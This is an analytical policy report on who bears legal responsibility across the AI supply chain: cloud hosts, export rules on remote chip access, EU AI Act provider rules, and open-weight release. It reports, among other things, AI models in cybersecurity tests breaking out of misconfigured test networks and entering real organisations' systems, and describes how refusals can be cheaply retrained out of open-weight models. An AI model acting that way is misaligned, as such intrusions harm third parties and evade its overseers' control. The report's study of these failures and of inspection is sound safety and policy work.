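A 2023 US executive order, which Heim and colleagues use as their case study, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This customer cannot have passed that threshold on these machines, whatever it was running. After about four months it could have, and the provider would have grounds to ask whether it had. The customer could avoid the question by splitting the work among several providers, so Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form that lets regulators add up a customer's computing across providers.

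Telling one kind of work from another is harder. In one experiment, software using only technical measurements identified the type of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that real data centres are more varied than research ones, and that a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm goes to a regulator.

A provider can also learn very little from the measurements about what a customer is using the chips for. It cannot currently confirm which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a promised safety test, without looking at confidential code and data. Its records could show that a company under sanctions had rented 5,000 chips, but not that a legitimate customer was breaking a developer's usage policy. Heim and colleagues also leave services that offer a ready-made model outside their main proposal, although the hosts of these services could see more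 because they handle the prompts.

### The American identification rule

The United States began to turn part of this into law. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or hold accounts, through a "Customer Identification Program" that met minimum standards, and to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models. The proposal relied on two executive orders, and President Trump revoked the more recent one in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy, lists the rule as proposed but not finalised, and the department does not appear to have adopted it since.

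In June 2026, an export-control order on access by foreign nationals led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not reliably tell the nationality of everyone sending requests, so it switched the models off for all its customers, according to *Verifying the Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal. The 2024 rule would probably not have solved this, because it would have identified the holders of cloud accounts, not each person who used a model through them.

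### California's rules on licensees and download sites

The *California AI Transparency Act* combines a compulsory contract with direct duties. It applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, who must embed a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require it by contract to preserve the system's ability to add the mark. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

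The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start of the Act from January to 2 August 2026. It also allows the state's attorney general and local government lawyers to seek a court order against a licensee that carries on after revocation. This solves the problem that defeated Dunlop, because a public authority can act against the licensee without a contract with it.

However, the 96 hours run from when the provider discovers the breach. If a licensee removes the mark on 1 March and the provider finds out on 1 June, the provider complies by revoking the licence by 5 June, after three months of unmarked images. The licensing clause does not require the provider to look for breaches, and a provider that values its licensees' fees has some reason not to. Inspection rights in the licence would help, but the provider would have to choose to include them.

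From 1 January 2027 the Act will also cover websites and apps that offer a system's source code or weights for download to Californians. They must not "knowingly" make available a system that does not add the marks. This is one of the few legal duties aimed at the redistribution of open weights. It does not seem to cover a cloud host that only answers requests, since its customers download nothing.

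A download site can fairly say that it does not know what each of its many uploaded models does, at least until somebody complains. The penalty is also modest, at $5,000 per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation for AI providers, large online platforms and makers of recording devices, but the clause does not list download sites. A site that left an unmarked model up for 30 days might therefore owe $5,000, while a provider would owe $150,000. Removing the model also does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

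### Who becomes the provider in Europe

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market. Unlike the voluntary Code of Practice, the Act also defines when somebody further down the supply chain becomes a provider.

Article 25 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a recruitment agency that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of that tool. The original provider loses that status for the new tool. It must still supply information and reasonable technical help, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned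 into a high-risk one. Developers therefore have good reason to put such a statement in their usage policies.

The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance the provider needs to comply. This gives a small buyer a legal argument when a large supplier refuses to answer questions. Suppliers that publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

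Companies that modify a general-purpose model face a different test. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much computing that was, the cutoff is instead a third of the Act's thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the most capable class of models. Its duties as provider cover only the modification, so it would document the data it added, for example, but not the data the original developer used.

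The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently meet this test. Suppose a developer trained an open-weight model with 6 × 10^24 operations. Someone who modifies it becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than 2 × 10^24 operations. Training the refusals out with a few thousand examples might take 10^19, which is 1/200,000 of that threshold. The amount of computing is a reasonable guide to how far someone has extended a model's abilities but a poor guide to whether they have removed its safeguards. The guidelines therefore don't cover the modifiers whom a developer with a safety commitment would most want the law to bind.

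The rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. For uses such as recruitment, the delay would last until December 2027 at the latest.

### Chips in overseas data centres

American export controls go further by placing duties on hosts in other countries. Companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to many destinations, and the government can attach security conditions to it. Alvarez & Marsal describes how two large operators in the Gulf, the Saudi research university KAUST and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, meet these conditions. The controls it describes include screening users' identities and affiliations before giving them access, approving each project separately, tracking hardware by serial number and restricting the export of trained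 weights. An independent security consultant monitors compliance.

The firm has a disclosed commercial interest in this arrangement. It is the government-approved consultant at KAUST, its team helped design G42's controls while working for another firm, and the white paper recommends making such consultants a permanent part of the system. The firm argues that the two projects prove the approach works, but its evidence is largely about the computers' speed and research output. This shows that scientists can work under the controls, but it is little evidence of whether the controls would catch a violation. The firm also concedes that both projects had unusual advantages, including the backing of heads of state and individually negotiated licences.

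Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could apparently rent them in a neighbouring country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this practice to the sharp rise in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, released a rule against such rentals.

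Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries access to computing power above a set threshold. That threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that exporters must check for any direct or indirect ownership by persons in those countries.

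WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the requirement also applies to a data centre that possesses the chips but had no part in importing them. If a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. This is a good answer to the problem of hidden information, because a host usually gains by staying silent about a problematic customer but under this rule could lose its supply of chips by doing so. The rule can also apply where a permitted customer trains or supplies models for a company in one of the listed countries, so exporters have to consider resellers too.

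The rule still has several gaps. BIS counts the computing power at a single data centre, or at linked centres that operate as a unit, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected centres, 7,000 in total, and stay below the threshold at each one. The rule also applies to chips sent abroad, so a data centre in Virginia appears to fall outside it. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have required an American cloud company to identify its foreign customers there.

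The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and that BIS had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to extend its powers. BIS now maintains that the ban has covered such rentals since 2023. The rule takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, expected on 19 November according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve the listed companies above the threshold then have 90 days to obtain a licence.

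### Chinese models in federal contracts

The export rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from getting American chips. On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, proposed prohibiting Chinese-developed models in federal information systems and in the performance of federal contracts, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they made 12 recommendations in all.

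The proposal would extend an order that the Department of Homeland Security issued in July, for civilian agencies, against one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that contractors must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek's products to the government or used them in its work. The inquiry also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. A contractor that finds any of these products has three business days to report them. Defence and intelligence agencies have separate orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that these define the forbidden products differently, so a company that sells to civilian agencies as well as defence or intelligence agencies may have to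 run two searches.

A government has several ways to check its contractors' software, each of which catches less than it seems to:

- It can monitor network traffic, which the department recommends to agencies according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). This can reveal an app that contacts servers in China, but an open-weight model on a contractor's own machine need not contact anyone.
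- It can examine bills from companies that sell access to models. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through one such service, OpenRouter, measured by volume of text, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, as Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports. Uren adds that models run on private machines do not appear in these figures.
- It can compare the hashes of a contractor's files with those of known Chinese models, but this finds only exact copies.
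- An inspector with access to the weights could compare the numbers themselves, since light retraining usually changes most of them only slightly. The contractor may not have the weights, however, if it rents the product from somebody else.

The most difficult case is a contractor that does not know what it bought. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi, a Chinese model (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). A contractor that adopted Composer 2 before the disclosure could have inquired, found nothing and signed a false declaration in good faith. The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from contractors that knowingly make false claims for payment, but this contractor would not have known its declaration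 was false. The government would do better to require model suppliers to disclose the base model, because the suppliers have that information.

The chairmen's proposal also has critics. Uren calls the report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* that a complete ban on open Chinese models could conflict with constitutional free speech protections. Chan and another analyst consider procurement rules more workable, since the government can choose what it buys.

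### When the signatory is a state

A state that signs an international commitment on AI will usually depend on private companies to keep it. Under international law, a company's conduct does not count as the state's merely because the company is based there. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute private conduct to a state in a few situations, mainly when the company exercises governmental powers or acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

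The International Court of Justice interprets control strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels. It did not attribute the rebels' violations of humanitarian law to the United States, however, because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they were committed. A state that only funds and licenses an AI company is much further from meeting that standard.

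The state can still break a duty of its own. Many treaties require due diligence, meaning the state must make serious efforts to prevent harmful private conduct. Seabed mining is a close parallel to AI commitments, because a private company may explore the international seabed only if a state sponsors it and takes on a duty to ensure that it follows the rules. In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that this is a duty of effort. The sponsoring state has to pass suitable laws and enforce them, but it is not liable for every breach by the company. The Chamber added that a state cannot meet the duty just by signing a contract with the company, which directly supports legislating rather than relying on contracts alone.

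Due diligence is also comparatively easy for other states to check. They may never see inside a foreign laboratory, but they can read the host state's laws and ask how many inspectors it employs and whom it has punished. But a diligent state owes nothing if a company deceives it, and the company may be unable to pay for the damage. The Chamber acknowledged this gap and suggested a trust fund to cover it.

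States can also agree to take full responsibility for their companies' breaches. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes each state internationally responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which it must authorise and continually supervise. An AI treaty with a similar clause would put a state in breach when its companies broke the rules, even if it had tried hard to stop them. This would give governments a strong reason to supervise their AI companies closely, but probably also a reason not to sign the treaty.

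### Cost, privacy and the risk of evasion

Legal duties cost money, which is harder for small firms to bear. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that a large overseas project needs 12 to 36 months to set up its full system of controls, and that doing so costs a single-digit percentage of the project's total. For a billion-dollar data centre, that is roughly $10 million to $90 million. People who understand export law, AI security and cloud engineering are also scarce. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their proposal covers only customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. That is plausible for their proposal, but less so for a ban on Chinese models, which would affect any small software company with a federal contract.

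The privacy problem grows as the law requires hosts to find out more. Recording a corporate customer's name and chip-hours reveals fairly little. To learn what the customer is doing, a host must either infer it from technical signals or read the customer's prompts and answers, which can conflict with confidentiality agreements and data protection law. Alvarez & Marsal describe this as only partly solved. They single out "vicarious use", in which an approved customer provides services to others whom the host cannot easily observe. A law that made hosts liable for such use would push them to read everything or turn away resellers.

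Companies can avoid a national law by moving. Heim and colleagues say their scheme depends on adoption by several countries, and the trade in rented chips supports their view. The new export rule partly solves this problem because it applies to American chips wherever they go. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. The United States has this influence only as long as foreign hosts need American chips. Domestic politics also limits it. In March, the department withdrew a draft rule that would have required permits for chip exports worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

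Making more firms legally responsible may also make each of them feel less responsible. An overseas data centre can involve a chip maker, an integrator, an operator, an outside consultant and a host government, and Alvarez & Marsal treat the division of liability among them as an open question. A developer might see the host's legal duty as replacing its own promise, even where it had promised more than the law requires. The GDPR, which binds both processor and controller, handles this better than Article 25 of the AI Act, which largely releases the original provider once another firm takes over the role.

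## The case for ending responsibility at hand-over

A developer of open-weight models could claim the relief that Article 25 of the AI Act gives some original providers and extend it to everything that happens after a download. The developer would be responsible for the model it published, and whoever modified, hosted or used a copy would be responsible for the rest. It would make no promises about what redistributors do.

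*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the most prominent recent defence of open weights, supplies much of the argument for this conclusion but does not reach it. Nvidia organised the open letter in July, while officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 companies and organisations signed it, including Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban and want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", but do not discuss who should pay when such a harm occurs.

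### Knowledge and control

We normally hold people responsible only for what they could have known about and prevented. After someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can undo almost nothing, as Partnership on AI notes in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. The developer can also find out very little, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models). A developer that promised nobody would misuse its model could therefore break that promise within hours without ever knowing.

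The technology site Techdirt (2026) also argues that the United States has tended to let a new technology go ahead and then reduce its dangers, and that attempts to vet technologies in advance have tended to work badly. For example, in 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable under copyright law for customers who copied films on its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. The Court noted that Sony's only contact with those customers was at the sale. In 2005 it refused the same protection to Grokster, a file-sharing company that had promoted illegal copying. By analogy, a developer that advertised its model as a hacking tool would have a weaker case than one that published a general assistant.

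Regulators vet medicines and aircraft before anyone may sell them, so the history is less one-sided than Techdirt implies. Whether an AI model is more like a video recorder or a medicine depends on what it can do, so the argument is much stronger for a model with modest capabilities than for one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Privacy, research and competition

A developer could monitor users only by building reporting into the model or by keeping the model on its own servers. For many users, either would defeat the purpose of downloading a model. Tse and colleagues mention users whose sensitive data must stay on their own premises and users without a reliable internet connection.

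Researchers would lose too. Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models, points out in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers discovered how shallow models' refusals are only because they could study the weights directly. Cybersecurity defenders also sometimes need a model that no supplier supervises. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with a commercial model, but its safeguards blocked the work, so the company switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM 5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

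The competition argument is that duties designed for companies that host their own models will drive out companies that don't. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics of the two companies' warnings about open weights, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which established firms obtain rules that protect them from rivals. Techdirt similarly argues that compulsory safety tests could become so expensive that only the largest firms can afford them.

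The argument is strongest against a duty to monitor users, because a developer could not meet that duty while keeping its model's weights open. It is weaker against a duty to test, because a company that can pay to train a model near the frontier can probably also pay several outside firms to examine it, and lawmakers can exempt smaller models.

### The party closest to the harm

Lawyers and economists often recommend placing a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to sort incoming patients by urgency, for example, would know which patients it treats, which mistakes would be dangerous and whether a nurse checks the results. The developer may not know that the hospital exists and could only guess at these details. Partnership on AI similarly says that firms building on a model have a crucial role in anticipating the risks of a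 particular use.

This works well for accidents, but if someone uses a model to attack a power company, the person closest to the harm is the attacker, who doesn't want to prevent it, so the duty has to fall on somebody else. The power company can patch its systems, and in the biological case a firm that makes DNA to order can screen its orders. Both are closer to the harm than the developer. But neither chose to release the capability, and a single precaution by the developer can often replace separate precautions by thousands of potential victims.

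### Permissive licences

Many developers put this position into practice through their choice of licence. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, under the Apache 2.0 licence in July 2026 (Willison, 2026). The licence lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model for any purpose, provided they keep certain notices and mark the files they change. It also disclaims warranties and most liability. Other developers list forbidden uses in their licences, which gives them at least a contractual claim against a redistributor. A developer that chooses Apache 2.0 gives up that claim and does not imply that it will police its users.

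The disclaimer binds only those who take the model under the licence. If someone uses the model to defraud a pensioner, she has not agreed to the disclaimer, so negligence or product liability law decides whether the developer is liable to her. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, partly supports the developers' position. It covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control as the manufacturer of the modified version.

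Open-source organisations have encouraged permissive licensing. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), written for Linux Foundation Europe, refers developers to a framework that recommends permissive licences for each part of a model. Osborne also welcomed a change in the third draft of the EU Code of Practice that let developers answer "none exists" when asked for their acceptable use policy.

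### The European exemptions

The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some duties, though Osborne warns that the exemptions are "not blank cheques". A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it need not appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

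To qualify for the exemption, the developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without charge. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) excludes licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users. It also treats a demand for users' personal data as payment, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. A developer that monitored its users for other reasons could therefore lose the exemption, which lends some support to the privacy argument.

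However, the Commission allows developers to verify users' identities before a download, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly. Licences may also restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, is stricter and requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose. A developer that refuses all restrictions on use is therefore choosing to go further than EU law requires.

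The exemptions don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of such models must meet every obligation, whatever the model's licence. They have to test the model against deliberate attack, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

Inkling probably falls just inside this category. A common rule of thumb counts six operations for each active parameter (the numbers the model uses for a given token) and each token of training data. Willison gives 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, so

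6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

If Thinking Machines offers the model in the EU, it can try to rebut the presumption by showing that Inkling does not match the most advanced models.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to recall a model. A recall would not reach private copies, however. Developers must also report incidents, but the developer of an open-weight model will learn mainly of those that somebody makes public.

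European law therefore supports the hand-over position only in part. It spares developers of less capable models some paperwork but leaves them with some liability for harm. It keeps developers of the most capable models responsible after release for risks they can no longer directly control. Tse and colleagues see a gap between the two, because it remains unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes.

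### Release as a choice

The main objection to ending responsibility at hand-over is that the developer chose to give up control. It could have kept the weights and sold access instead, and it knew it could not reverse the choice.

The developer can foresee the kinds of misuse, even if it cannot foresee who will misuse the model. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, which people with no skill can then download and run. The Commission accepts that when a modification is large enough to make the modifier a provider, the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how it will change the model's risks. But refusals are routinely removed, so this does not excuse a developer for failing to foresee their removal.

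Defenders of release can answer that foreseeing harm is not enough to make someone responsible, since carmakers know that some drivers will kill people but are not responsible for those deaths. They can add that a new model adds little harm if equally capable ones are already available. Thinking Machines relied on this comparison when it concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

That reasoning is sound for a single release, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can accumulate. As an invented example, suppose 20 releases each have an independent 1% chance of enabling a serious attack that would not otherwise have happened. Each developer can fairly call its own contribution small, but the chance of at least one such attack is about 18% (1 − 0.99^20).

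A developer that can do nothing once a model is released can still do a good deal beforehand. Thinking Machines tested Inkling internally and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions that no longer refused harmful requests, and found that they gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models. This was the right thing to test because some users will run the model with its refusals removed.

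A developer can also widen access in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security partners examined the model first, then Z.AI widened access through its own service, and it released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. A developer can still stop at any stage before the last. Thinking Machines recommends a similar sequence, in which users retrain a model on the developer's servers before anyone can download it. The advice is sensible, though Thinking Machines sells such a service. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of release and objects that people often treat openness as a goal in itself. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users.

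### Anthropic's position

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, was the most prominent company not to sign the July letter. Explaining why in a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect companies such as Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals and terrorists, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

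Amodei instead asked for compulsory pre-release safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk because developers lose control of them, but he would use the tests to determine whether they do. He also wants tighter controls on chips for China and action against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

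Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly over security. The signatories argue that broad access helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. He considers the opposite at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence against it would take years. Hugging Face's experience supports the signatories on hacking but is a poor guide to biology, because protecting a population takes longer than patching a server.

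Critics focused on Anthropic's motives. Techdirt argued that if tests catch dangerous models, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hampers cheaper competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought the company's case against China might be right as American policy but was not a safety argument. Shortly before Amodei's statement, The Next Web observed that Anthropic had a direct commercial grievance, since the White House had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to build the open-weight Kimi K3. It added that this did not make the safety case wrong.

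Amodei's proposed tests take place before release, which matters more to a signatory. He did not ask open-weight developers to monitor the people who download their models or to answer for what those people do. He and the letter's signatories disagree less about responsibility after hand-over than their quarrel suggests.

### Whether built-in safeguards last

A developer could promise more if its safeguards stayed in the model after others modified it, but at present they usually don't. Thinking Machines says nobody can treat refusals as a durable safeguard in an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues agree, and add that users can accidentally weaken refusals while adapting a model to harmless work. Even an honest redistributor may therefore unknowingly pass on a less safe model.

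Published results can make safeguards look stronger than they are. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that safety tests often cover only the original model, not the modified versions people will run. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that defences designed to resist malicious retraining weaken as the retraining continues, and reports that repeat tests overturned favourable conclusions about two of them.

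Removing dangerous material from the training data looks more promising, because a model cannot simply reveal what it never learned. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences, although a user can still supply the missing information, and researchers do not yet know exactly which material to remove. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute its durability in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, finding that removing information does not by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to relearn it. Filtering can still be worthwhile, since the released model knows less to begin with, but a developer should not present it as secure against tampering. Researchers have also tried to confine dangerous abilities to separate parts of a model that the developer can withhold, but so far only on a small scale.

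### Promises that survive hand-over

A developer that disclaims responsibility for later use can still honestly promise what it will do before release, but not what other people will do afterwards.

| Act completed before release | Outcome the developer cannot guarantee |
|---|---|
| It removed a specified class of documents from the training data | Nobody will teach the model what they contained |
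| Outside testers examined the model with and without its refusals, and it published their findings | Nobody will run the model without its refusals |
| Selected defenders had access 60 days before everyone else | Defenders will have fixed the weaknesses they found |
| It published the model's known dangers with the weights | Redistributors will pass the warnings on |

Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed both the July letter and the White House Accord, whose first layer covers the monitoring of models in deployment. They can keep that commitment for an open-weight model only on machines they run or can monitor. They would do better to say so than to let the public assume the promise covers every copy.

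The developer controls the acts in the left-hand column, so it has little excuse for promising only "reasonable efforts" to perform them. Open weights also make some of these promises easier to verify, because any competent laboratory can download the model and repeat the tests. Data filtering is harder to check because most developers keep their training data private. Willison found almost nothing of interest in Inkling's training data documentation. An auditor would need to see the data itself, preferably before release, while the developer can still correct a failure.

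## Whether inspection finds a contractor's failures

A contract can give a signatory the right to inspect a contractor's work, but that right helps only if inspections find failures. The best-documented test of this in AI is the case of Irregular, a testing firm whose misconfigured systems let models break into real organisations' computers. The first known incident happened in January 2026, but neither Irregular nor the developers that hired it noticed anything until late July.

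### One testing firm, four developers

Irregular is a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. Under its earlier name, Pattern Labs, it worked with Anthropic on the scheme for encrypting model weights. It builds simulated computer networks in which developers measure how well their unreleased models can hack. In a typical exercise, known as capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to see what the model could do without them, so safety depends heavily on keeping the simulated network cut off from the real internet.

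Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but the machines were connected. The review found three incidents, across six runs, in which models got into the systems of real organisations, often after treating them as part of the exercise. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation.

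That search missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access and included this incident. Anthropic found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was going to review the incidents independently. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic might never have found the January incident if it had not been preparing its records for an outsider.

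### Who knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, and nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic will find first |
| May | Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate case, in which its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic begins searching its transcripts, stops its hacking tests and finds three incidents |
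| 27 July | Anthropic informs Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular informs OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first report |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its own, and Meta confirms an incident the same week |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |
| September | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident, and Google confirms its three |

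No one discovered any of these incidents through routine supervision. Anthropic began looking because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, a different kind of failure that involved an unknown software flaw. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, in both cases the party that caused the incident held the main record of it and read that record only after an outside event. Anthropic already had the transcripts, so it did not need a stronger audit clause to find its incidents.

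The customer then told the contractor about the problem, whereas an incident-notice clause assumes that the contractor will tell the customer. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July. This seems to be wrong about Anthropic, which says it told Irregular. The other three did hear from Irregular. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days after Anthropic's call, so Irregular found other affected customers quickly once it knew what to look for.

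Google publicly confirmed its incidents seven weeks after Anthropic's report, although Irregular attributes all the incidents to one underlying issue. Google had decided not to publish because its model had done no damage, and it confirmed the incidents only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. It had already informed the three businesses and the federal authorities. An outsider who read only the first announcement would have thought that one developer had a problem with one supplier.

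### Why neither side had checked

Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and says neither company knew about it. In their first accounts, neither company explained what each had expected the other to do. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, so an open connection was conceivable in its line of work. Each company may have assumed that the other had settled whether the connection should be open.

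Anthropic says either company could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing every route to the internet before the runs began, watching the logs during the runs, or reading more of the transcripts and network records afterwards. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

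A sample was unlikely to be enough. Suppose that Anthropic had reviewed a randomly chosen share *s* of the 141,006 runs. The chance of picking at least one of the six runs it later identified is about

1 − (1 − *s*)^6

which comes to 6% for a 1% sample and 47% for a 10% sample. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review 39% of the runs, or about 55,000. The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises a breach on reaching it. The runs in question each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and most of what a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack because it is supposed to.

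Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* makes the same point in the firm's defence. Customers typically want results from thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. The breaches occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and existing monitoring tools also flag most of the legitimate activity as malicious. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that a testing firm should have solved this problem before selling its services.

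Irregular's explanation is reasonable for transcripts but not for the connection itself. The breaches were rare, but the fault that made them possible was part of the environment. Before the first run, an engineer could have tried to load an outside website from one of the machines, and it would probably have loaded. Inspectors generally do better to look for the condition that allows a failure than for the failure itself, because the condition is usually far more common.

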